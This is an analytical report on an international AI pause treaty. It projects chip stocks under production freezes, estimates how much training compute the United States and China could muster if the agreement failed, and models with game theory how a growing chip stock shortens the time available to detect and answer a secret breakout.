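If production is frozen at 33 million chips a year, the stock before wear grows from 50 million at signing to 83 million after one year, 117 million after two and 150 million after three, triple the starting figure. If the stock had instead kept tripling every year, it would have reached 1,350 million after three years, or 27 times the starting figure. The freeze therefore makes the stock 89% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

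The table shows the chip stock as a multiple of its starting size under three rules. Each rule has one row without wear and one in which 20% of the stock wears out every year, equivalent to an average chip life of five years.

| Rule during the pause | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues, no wear | 3 | 27 | 243 | 59,049 |
| Growth continues, 20% wear | 2.8 | 25 | 221 | 53,700 |
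| Production frozen, no wear | 1.7 | 3 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Production frozen, 20% wear | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Production stops, no wear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Production stops, 20% wear | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

While growth continues, wear never removes more than about 9% of the stock, because old chips are few compared with new ones. Under a freeze, the stock eventually levels off when yearly losses equal yearly production. Its size is then yearly production multiplied by average chip lifetime. Here that is 33 million times five years, or 167 million H100-equivalents, which is 3.3 times the starting stock. The ceiling would be twice the starting stock if chips lasted three years, and four times if they lasted six.

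The projections for continued growth are believable only for the first few years. After five years at that rate, the world would have about 12 billion H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that its data centres needed about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. Even if efficiency improved by 40% a year, 12 billion would need about 2.5 terawatts, nearly twice the entire US generating capacity that Dean projects for 2027. Money would also run short. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of gross world product, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing at recent rates unless AI transforms the economy. The ten-year figure of 59,049 only illustrates the effect of tripling and is unsuitable for planning.

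The rows for frozen production depend much less on assumptions about past growth. If the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year instead of tripling, three more years of growth would multiply it by 18 instead of 27, but three years of frozen production would still multiply it by 2.8.

The table's figures are quite sensitive to what the treaty freezes. They assume a freeze on the total computing power that factories produce each year. If the treaty instead froze the number of chips produced, chip speed could keep rising. At 1.6-fold a year, that would make the stock grow 6.5-fold in three years, before wear. A freeze on spending would fall in between, with the stock growing about 4.5-fold if chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year.

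How much the stock can grow also depends on the period used as the baseline for the freeze. When production grows 2.5-fold a year, the last quarter's output is about a third higher than the year's quarterly average. A treaty that used the latest quarter as its baseline would allow the stock to grow 3.7-fold in three years, while one that used the whole year's output would allow it to triple.

If production stops, the size of the stock depends on how chips age. The equation handles this crudely, because a fixed yearly loss assumes that a new chip is as likely to drop out as an old one. If every chip instead worked for exactly five years, 89% of the stock would still be running three years into the pause, because the stock is young when the pause starts. Under a steady yearly loss of 20%, only 51% would be. With the five-year lifespan, 67% would remain after four years and none after five.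 Real chips probably fall between these two cases, with a few failing early and many wearing out at around the same time. A treaty that relied on wear to shrink the stock could therefore take several years to have much effect. In a pause of one to three years, stopping production mainly prevents the stock from growing.

### How well an earlier forecast has held up

Any plan for a long pause depends on projections of the stock, and at least one projection is old enough to check. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock would grow from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. He calculated growth of about 2.25-fold a year by multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly gain in the speed of a given area of silicon by a 1.65-fold yearly gain in the area produced. His unit is almost identical to Epoch AI's, so their numbers can be compared.

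| End of year | Dean's figure, millions | Epoch AI's figure, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 53, if additions grow 2.5-fold a year |
| 2027 | 100 | about 135, on the same assumption |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was within about 10% of Epoch AI's count, a gap smaller than the count's margin of error. But two mistakes partly cancelled out. Dean started from a higher figure than Epoch AI's, mostly because he counted more chips from before 2024, a period for which Epoch AI has no data on several manufacturers. He then underestimated growth. His forecast for the end of 2026 may be about a quarter too low. If current growth holds, the stock will pass 100 million around September 2027, about three months earlier than he forecast.

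He also named packaging and memory as the bottlenecks, correctly, though he underestimated how fast the industry could expand in spite of them.

This is a good record, but the forecast is less than two years old and was made during a boom, with no treaty in force. The record is much weaker evidence about a ten-year pause, because small differences in the yearly growth rate become very large over a decade, and even the measured rate depends on the period chosen. Epoch AI estimated from data beginning in 2022 that quarterly sales of computing power were growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The later estimate, which starts in 2024 and leaves out the surge of 2023, is 2.5-fold. Over three years, the higher rate would multiply sales by 36 and the lower rate by 16.

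### The growth that Plan A allows

The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows much more hardware growth than any freeze. It pauses progress in AI software from about 2030 but lets the chip stock keep growing, on the reasoning that extra compute is a safer way to make AI more capable than new algorithms. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, criticises this choice and quotes growth rates from the plan's supplement of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, then 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040.

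Growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year multiplies the stock by about 5 each year (10^0.7). Over the three years from the start of 2030 to the start of 2033, that comes to 2.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 126, which Forethought rounds to 100. It then adds one more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2, the middle of the later range. Those seven years total 1.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 79, which it also rounds to 100. Over the full decade, the stock grows by 4 orders of magnitude, a 10,000-fold increase.

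The arithmetic is correct, but the second factor of 100 is less certain than the first. If the stock grew at 0.1 orders of magnitude a year after 2033, the later increase would be only 20-fold, while at 0.3 it would be about 300-fold. The total for the decade could therefore be roughly 2,500 to 40,000 times the stock of 2030.

Fivefold growth a year is also about twice the present rate of 2.6-fold, and it would start from a much larger base. Today's packaging lines, memory plants and power grids could not support it. Forethought says the economy under the plan would have AI-powered industry and robots that could build chip factories quickly, so this growth seems to depend on AI having removed most of the present bottlenecks. If that doesn't happen, the stock will grow far less during the pause. That will also limit the danger Forethought sees in a growing stock, which is that the intelligence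 explosion would be much faster if the deal collapsed.

Even the lowest growth rate in Plan A's slow phase after 2033 would keep chip factories running at about the level they had reached by the end of the boom. After several years of fivefold annual growth, about 80% of the stock would be less than a year old. If the parties then held production constant, the stock would still grow between 3.2-fold and 5.8-fold over the next six years, depending on how fast chips wear out. The plan's lowest rate, 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, comes to 4-fold over the same period.

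An early freeze would have a far larger effect. If the stock had been tripling until the pause began in 2030 and the parties froze production then, the stock would be between 3 and 8 times larger by 2040 instead of 10,000 times larger.

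## How much compute each side could use when an agreement fails

A larger chip stock gives every country more to train with if the agreement fails, but no country could put all its chips into training at once. How many it could use depends first on how the agreement ends. Chips that matter a great deal when a treaty expires may be of little use to a country secretly breaking one.

### How agreements end

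Some agreements expire on a set date or, as AI Impacts notes, once a stated condition is met. All parties become free to train at the same moment, and because they can anticipate this, they can book data centres and prepare software in advance without breaking any rule. The compute each side can use then depends on its number of declared chips (those on the agreement's register), because these make up nearly all of the stock.

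A repeal gives less warning and may free only one side. If a US court struck down the law that enforced the treaty at home, US developers could start training while Chinese developers were still bound. The US head start would depend on how many declared chips were in the United States and how long China took to respond.

Open withdrawal works much the same way, except that a government chooses the date. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites that deal, which lasted barely two years, as a warning about how long a compute agreement might last. A government that withdraws can use its declared chips immediately, unless the other parties destroy them or switch them off. If they do, its reserves become its main source of compute.

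In a secret breach, a party stays in the agreement but trains beyond the agreed limit. It can't openly cut off its customers to free up chips or start up a reserve that inspectors visit. It can use only uncounted chips and any declared chips it can misuse without the inspectors noticing. Even a major power could attempt this. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

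An agreement can also end in stages. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. In between, Russia said it would keep to the limits, but inspections had stopped. If a compute agreement ended this way, each side would spend years guessing about the other's chips before the limits on training formally expired.

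### From chips to training compute

The compute available for a training run is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take 1 million H100-equivalents, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, and run them at 40% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

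1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 3,500 times the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, so they pass the limit in about 42 minutes. Inspectors who visited such a site once a day could miss the entire run. They would need instruments that monitor the site continuously, and Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology in Plan A would take another one to two years to develop.

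None of the four terms is known exactly, but errors of the usual size don't change the conclusion. If utilisation were only 20% and a third of the chips were unavailable, the run would still come to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate could just as easily be too low, because it uses the H100's 16-bit speed, and developers who train with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice that.

H100-equivalents are better suited to this calculation than to most others. Epoch AI converts chips by their maximum 8-bit speed. It says the results are approximate but most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. In inference, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory often matters more.

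The difference has become large. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips explain most of the gap, since they provide about 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the peak speed. A treaty body that judged a country's training potential by its inference capacity would therefore have overestimated that year's growth by a factor of about 1.8. (The inference figures are themselves theoretical. In a test with one model, Kimi K3, the newest of these chips delivered about half the predicted output.)

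### Declared chips in the United States and China

The United States has far more chips than any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, shows the American share of new compute rising from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period, but they were slower on average.

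*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an older count, puts China's share somewhat higher, with 15% of performance in China and 75% in the United States as of March 2025, in a dataset of 500 large systems. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. Smuggled chips make China's total more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's AI compute, and the top of the range would be more than half.

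If the world's stock is about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, these shares give the United States about 38 million and China about 5.3 million. The table applies the formula to both totals and to two individual sites.

| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Size of a 100-day run | Time to pass 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia | about 60,000 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 12 hours |
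| SpaceX's Colossus 2, Tennessee | about 860,000 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 48 minutes |
| Every chip in China | 5.3 million | 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP | 8 minutes |
| Every chip in the United States | 38 million | 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP | 1 minute |

Colossus 2 is the world's largest AI data centre, with a power capacity of about 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. The first Colossus, the largest system in March 2025, needed 300 megawatts. The table's count of 860,000 H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 assumes that each uses 1.1 kilowatts, the average for OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. That count may be too low, because a newer site probably uses less power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI puts the Horinger site's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's.

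The bottom two rows are upper limits. The gap between them and the largest single site is one reason to doubt that any country could quickly use close to its national total.

### A US national project

Berg and Ho (2025) give the most detailed public estimate of how much compute a country could muster in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI. They consider a US government project that pools the private sector's AI compute and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They conclude that it could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest run known when they wrote.

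They base one of their two estimates of the figure on spending. Annual spending on the Apollo program peaked at about 0.8% of US GDP, or $244 billion at today's GDP. If 80% of that went to hardware each year for three years, and each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year, the chips could perform 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision.

The other estimate starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's revenue growth to 2027, multiplied by the American share of AI compute and subtracted the value of ageing chips. This gave 27 million H100-equivalents. By the formula, these could perform 0.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit speed, or about 1.9 × 10^29 at 8-bit speed, which matches their headline figure.

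Their chip forecast already looks too low. Even if the world's stock at the end of 2026 is only 37 million H100-equivalents, the bottom of the plausible range, the American share of 72% comes to about 27 million, a year earlier than they forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because they left out Google's TPU chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Still, a national project would no longer need three years of Apollo-sized spending to reach this scale, because the chips exist and the government would only have to get hold of them.

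Berg and Ho's power estimate is weaker. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. Their notes list 40% utilisation among the assumptions, apparently because they assume that a chip working at 40% of its rated speed draws 40% of its rated power. Chips in a real training run draw much closer to full power. At full rated power, the chips would need about 18.5 gigawatts.

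Later data support this. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that just over 15 million H100-equivalents would need more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At that rate, 27 million would need about 18 gigawatts. More efficient chips will lower this figure by the end of 2027, and cooling will raise it. The 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants planned for 2027 probably wouldn't be enough to run the whole project in one place, although Berg and Ho thought it would be.

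### Why a country could not use every chip at once

A local power shortage matters less if the chips can stay where they are. Under a treaty that does not restrict inference, nearly all declared chips would already be running in data centres with a working electricity supply. Power would then be an obstacle mainly for a government that wanted to gather its chips at a single site or start using chips it had kept in reserve.

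Chips that stay at separate sites are harder to use together. During training, chips must keep combining their results, which they do over short, very fast cables within a data centre. Links between sites are slower, so the chips spend more time waiting. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of frontier models.

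That figure probably understates what a large company could do with its own sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its model Gemini Ultra across several data centres, linked by its own high-capacity fibre. A government with time to prepare could build such links too. Without them, the largest American run would be limited to one site like Colossus 2, with about 2% of the country's chips. The other 98% could still run experiments or generate training data, so poor links would shrink the biggest run much more than they would shrink the total amount of research.

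The chips are also divided among several owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The companies that would most want to use it for a large training run often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud providers, which have many other customers. Some American-owned chips are in other countries, whose governments could cut them off during a crisis.

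A government with emergency powers could override chip owners and pool their chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing chips would give the largest US project four to five times as much compute and move AI scaling forward by about a year.

China might pool its chips more readily than the United States. The AI Futures Project argues that the relevant measure is the compute concentrated in a single project. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario *AI 2027*, China brings two thirds of its compute into one national effort while American chips stay scattered. With today's totals, that effort would have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. An American developer with 10% of the world's stock would have 5.3 million, an advantage of about 1.5 to 1, although the two countries' totals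 differ by 7 to 1. This is a scenario, however, and the Horinger site is too small to suggest that China has started to concentrate its chips on that scale.

Extra chips can't fully make up for the time needed to prepare software. After years under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, nobody would have recent experience with a run 10,000 times larger. Berg and Ho point out that developers normally work up to a big run through smaller ones that expose faults, and they suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. AI Impacts similarly says that a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a team that did one of 10^27 a year earlier.

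The test runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would take only about three days in total on 1 million H100-equivalents. Most of the delay would come from engineers diagnosing and fixing problems, and no source estimates how long that would take. A party that plans its exit can do some of this work beforehand, which is another reason a known expiry date is so different from a sudden collapse.

Most declared chips would be serving customers, and a company that moved them to training would lose that income. In mid-2026, for example, Anthropic's revenue was about $46 billion a year, or roughly $13 billion over 100 days. The US government could repay that much if it thought the training run important enough.

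Diverting chips would disrupt a country more as its people came to depend on AI. In Plan A, AI systems soon become able to do most white-collar work, and citizens receive a dividend tied to the amount of compute. Diverting half the chips from that economy would cause widespread disruption, more like a general strike than one company's bad quarter. It would also be hard to hide, because a rival that saw AI services fail across the country would have good reason to suspect that a breakout had begun.

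There are no good measurements of how much compute these obstacles would subtract in total, but the national totals are so far above the legal limit that even a large reduction would leave both countries well over it. If each country could use only a tenth of its chips, a 100-day run would still reach about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in the United States, some 13,000 times the MIRI limit, and 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in China. The obstacles matter more for the race between the two countries, because they may not slow both sides equally.

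### Reserves

A party that lost its declared chips would fall back on its reserve. Plan A includes such reserves, which it calls cold storage. Under the plan, the United States and China can each destroy the other's working data centres, but that threat does not extend to chips in cold storage.

According to Forethought, China holds a much larger share of the working chips than of the reserves, because the plan lets it nearly catch up in working compute but keeps the reserves in their pre-deal proportions.

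| Chips under Plan A | United States | China | Rest of the world | US chips for each Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 |
| Reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |

The ratio between the two countries is 35 to 20, or roughly 2 to 1, while the working chips survive, but 80 to 8, or 10 to 1, if only the reserves survive. The change comes entirely from the rule for dividing the reserves, since nobody builds or moves a chip. The 80% and 8% shares also look like a reasonable guess at how compute is divided before the deal, because they are close to the two countries' recent shares of new compute, and the American share has been growing.

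The 10 to 1 ratio holds only if almost all the working chips are destroyed. Forethought says that reserves match the countries' pre-deal levels. If this applies to the number of chips as well as each country's share, and the world's stock grows 10,000-fold over the decade, as Forethought's growth figures imply, the reserves would be one ten-thousandth of the working chips in 2040.

Suppose that one working chip in 10,000 survived, in the same proportions as before. The survivors would equal the reserves. The United States would have 35 + 80 = 115 parts and China 20 + 8 = 28, a ratio of about 4 to 1. If one in 1,000 survived, the ratio would be back to about 2 to 1. An attack that destroyed 99.9% of all working chips would therefore leave the balance close to where it had been.

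Even a small share of a large stock can be a lot of chips. If the pre-deal stock were no bigger than today's 53 million H100-equivalents, China's 8% would be about 4 million, enough to perform about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a 100-day run. The figure would probably be much higher by 2030.

How soon a party could use its reserve chips depends on where it keeps them. If they are in finished data centres with the power off, the owner could probably start using them within days or weeks. If they are in boxes, the owner has to install them first. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, although even 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. An agreement that let parties keep boxed chips but no spare buildings or power would still give them insurance, but they could not use the chips in a surprise breakout.

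### Uncounted chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that the parties to Plan A could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the plan. A cheating party might hide the remaining 1.5%, which Astral Codex Ten describes once as a share of all existing chips and once as a share of China's. The world's stock is 53 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5% of it is about 800,000, close to the capacity of Colossus 2. Used for 100 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. If the 1.5% refers only to China's chips, China could hide about 80,000, enough for 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the same period.

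The case for such a high figure is that AI chips are hard to hide. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one or the other. Most of the finished chips go into data centres too large to conceal. Inspectors could trace the rest to the final customer through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

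Smuggling is the best reason for doubt. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's stock of AI chips was about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by then is more than twice that, and its lowest estimate is about the same. All of these chips had passed through somebody's sales records, but American officials evidently did not use those records to trace them in time.

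Smuggled chips may still be traceable. The smugglers were hiding them from American export officials, who can't inspect data centres in China, but inspectors under a treaty could. Trade records can also provide evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

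A second difficulty is that nobody outside the industry knows the total to within 1.5%. The margin of error in Epoch AI's count is far too wide to show whether a small share is missing. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' production records and would have to trust them. They would also have to count unfinished parts, such as the millions of dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. Nobody has yet attempted such a count, so the 98.5% figure is best read as an informed guess about how well a determined effort would go.

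A party with uncounted chips still has to train on them without being noticed. Electricity use would reveal one large site, so MIRI studied whether a party could spread the work over many small ones. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than any yet built. Based on this work, MIRI extended the monitoring rule in its draft treaty. The rule already covered any group of chips faster than 16 H100s, and it now also covers any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites.

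MIRI concludes that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. It would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician could report the operation, and the draft treaty offers whistleblowers rewards and protection. Inspecting one site might also reveal its connections to the others.

MIRI's argument seems persuasive for the very large operation it describes, but it depends mostly on people disclosing the operation or inspectors finding it by luck, and very little on a shortage of chips. Ten thousand sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each would hold no more than 160,000, about 0.3% of the world's stock. The 1.5% that Plan A might fail to trace could supply that several times over. MIRI attaches no probability to its conclusion, and its simulator goes well beyond anything that experiments have tested. The full report had not yet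 appeared when MIRI published the summary in April 2026.

Ordinary devices are a much smaller worry than AI chips. Astral Codex Ten cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. No government could use that many in secret.

The threat from uncounted chips should shrink as a pause goes on, provided inspectors control new production. Hidden chips wear out, and their owner can't easily replace them. But the number of declared chips a party could misuse grows with the declared stock. Under Plan A's 10,000-fold growth, a party that could secretly divert 1% of the world's working chips in 2040 would have 100 times as much compute as the whole world had in 2030.

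## How a growing stock shortens the time to answer a breach

If a country secretly starts a forbidden training programme, the other party has to notice, decide how to respond and act before the cheat gains a lasting advantage. The time available for this is the response window, and it is the main reason a country might stay in an agreement with a rival it doesn't trust. Negotiators built the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around such a window. It was about a year under the deal and shrank to less than two weeks after the deal broke down.

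### Breakout time in Iran

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to a few per cent for power stations and to about 90% for weapons. By the standard formula, enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes roughly 70% of the work of enriching it to 90%, and reaching 60% takes about 99%. A country with a stock of partly enriched uranium has therefore already done much of the work. How fast it can do the rest depends on its centrifuges.

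The deal limited both the stock and the centrifuges. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process) enriched to no more than 3.67%, about a quarter of what it would have needed for one bomb. It could enrich with only 5,060 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. American officials estimated that these caps lengthened breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

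Iran began exceeding the limits about a year after the United States left the deal. On 1 July 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, confirmed that the stock had passed 300 kilograms. Iran later enriched some of its uranium to 20% and then to 60%, and installed faster centrifuges. In January 2021 Antony Blinken, about to become US secretary of state, told senators that breakout time had fallen to three or four months. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told a House committee in February 2023 that it was about 12 days, compared with 12 months in 2018. The IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs after a little more enrichment. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites that month.

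These estimates cover only the uranium, and Iran would have needed more time to build a weapon. They also don't separate the effect of a larger stock from the effects of higher enrichment and better centrifuges.

An AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like enriched uranium, because it does work rather than storing work already done. If a country breaks out of the agreement, having more chips doesn't reduce the computation it needs for a prohibited training run, but it lets the country finish sooner.

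Iran's stock also grew because Iran broke its limits, so every increase the inspectors reported was a warning. Under an agreement that limits only training, chips accumulate legally, so the time to answer a breach can shrink without any violation to report. But chips come from so few companies that their supply is easier to control than uranium's.

Physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute would produce a decisive AI system. An estimate of breakout time for AI therefore has to compare a cheat's progress with its rival's.

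### Why a secret programme catches up sooner

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the time available to answer a breach. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. It starts when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from start to end in 18 months.

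The follower advances partly through its own research, which depends on its compute, and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap shrinks, so most of its later progress has to come from its own research. This is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

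In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time imply that δG/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research, is about 3.9.

If both countries pause all work on more capable systems, the gap between their best models stays the same, but their chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. Research capacity therefore doubles every year.

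A follower that breaks out after a year of the pause starts with twice the research capacity it had when the pause began. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 rather than halving, because the extra chips speed up its own research but not diffusion. After two years, its research capacity has quadrupled and its catch-up time is 5.74 months.

A response time that is short enough at the start of a pause can be too long a year later. Suppose the parties design their monitoring to detect and answer any breakout within ten months. If the follower breaks out at the start of the pause, the response comes two months before it would overtake the leader, but if it breaks out at month 12, the response comes about six weeks after it has done so.

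### What each side would pay to watch the other

A shorter window for answering a breach doesn't end an agreement by itself, because the parties could respond with more monitoring. Gan uses a game-theoretic model to find the point at which they would no longer want to pay for that monitoring.

Each country either pauses or advances. It values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4, and the two countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90% if neither country advances, 80% if one does and 60% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. These numbers give four payoffs.

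| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + ½ × 4) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

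With monitoring, a compliant country may discover a breakout in time. It then restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of discovery within the response window, cheating doesn't pay as long as

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This holds when p is at least 0.32, so inspectors need only about a one-in-three chance of finding a breakout in time.

Gan measures the intensity of monitoring, m, as the average number of discoveries per month while a breakout is under way. Over a window of w months, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout is therefore 0.383/w discoveries per month, so halving the window doubles it.

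Pausing together is worth 2.5 to each country and racing is worth 1.0, so each gains 1.5 from the agreement and will spend no more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price of 27 per unit of m, this buys 1.5/27 = 0.0556 discoveries per month. That deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Compute, as a multiple of the start | Catch-up time, months | Monitoring needed, discoveries per month | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
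|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 2 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 4 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 8 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 18.9, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter a breakout, but doing so would leave them worse off than racing. At month 24, for example, each country's payoff would be 0.70 with the agreement and 1.0 without it. In the game, both countries then refuse to continue, although neither has cheated and the gap between their models hasn't changed.

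### What brings the date forward or puts it off

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Catch-up time needed, months | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
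| The agreement requires equal safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

Unlike the other dates, month 31.8 marks when the game stops applying, not when cooperation fails. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and by month 31.8 the time left is no longer than the time a follower needs to catch up. A follower that broke out later would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

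Safety research helps by making the agreement more valuable. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Gan's simulation suggests that requiring the follower to match the leader, if inspectors could check this, would cut the risk of catastrophe during a compliant three-year pause by 32%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game, which lowers it to 6.8% and raises the payoff from pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and can afford more monitoring. The benefit would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

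The last row shows a problem for agreements between closely matched countries. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up 4.4 months after the pause starts. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, which is more than either side would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could start.

### Two countries that start level

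If the two countries have equally capable models, a secret programme puts the cheat ahead on its first day, so the catch-up time is zero. What matters then is how large a lead would be decisive. Gan supposes that a breakout becomes decisive once the cheat has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first Δ months. The window at month d of the pause is

window = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

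where γ is the growth rate of research capacity. Since capacity doubles every 12 months, powers of two make the formula easier to use:

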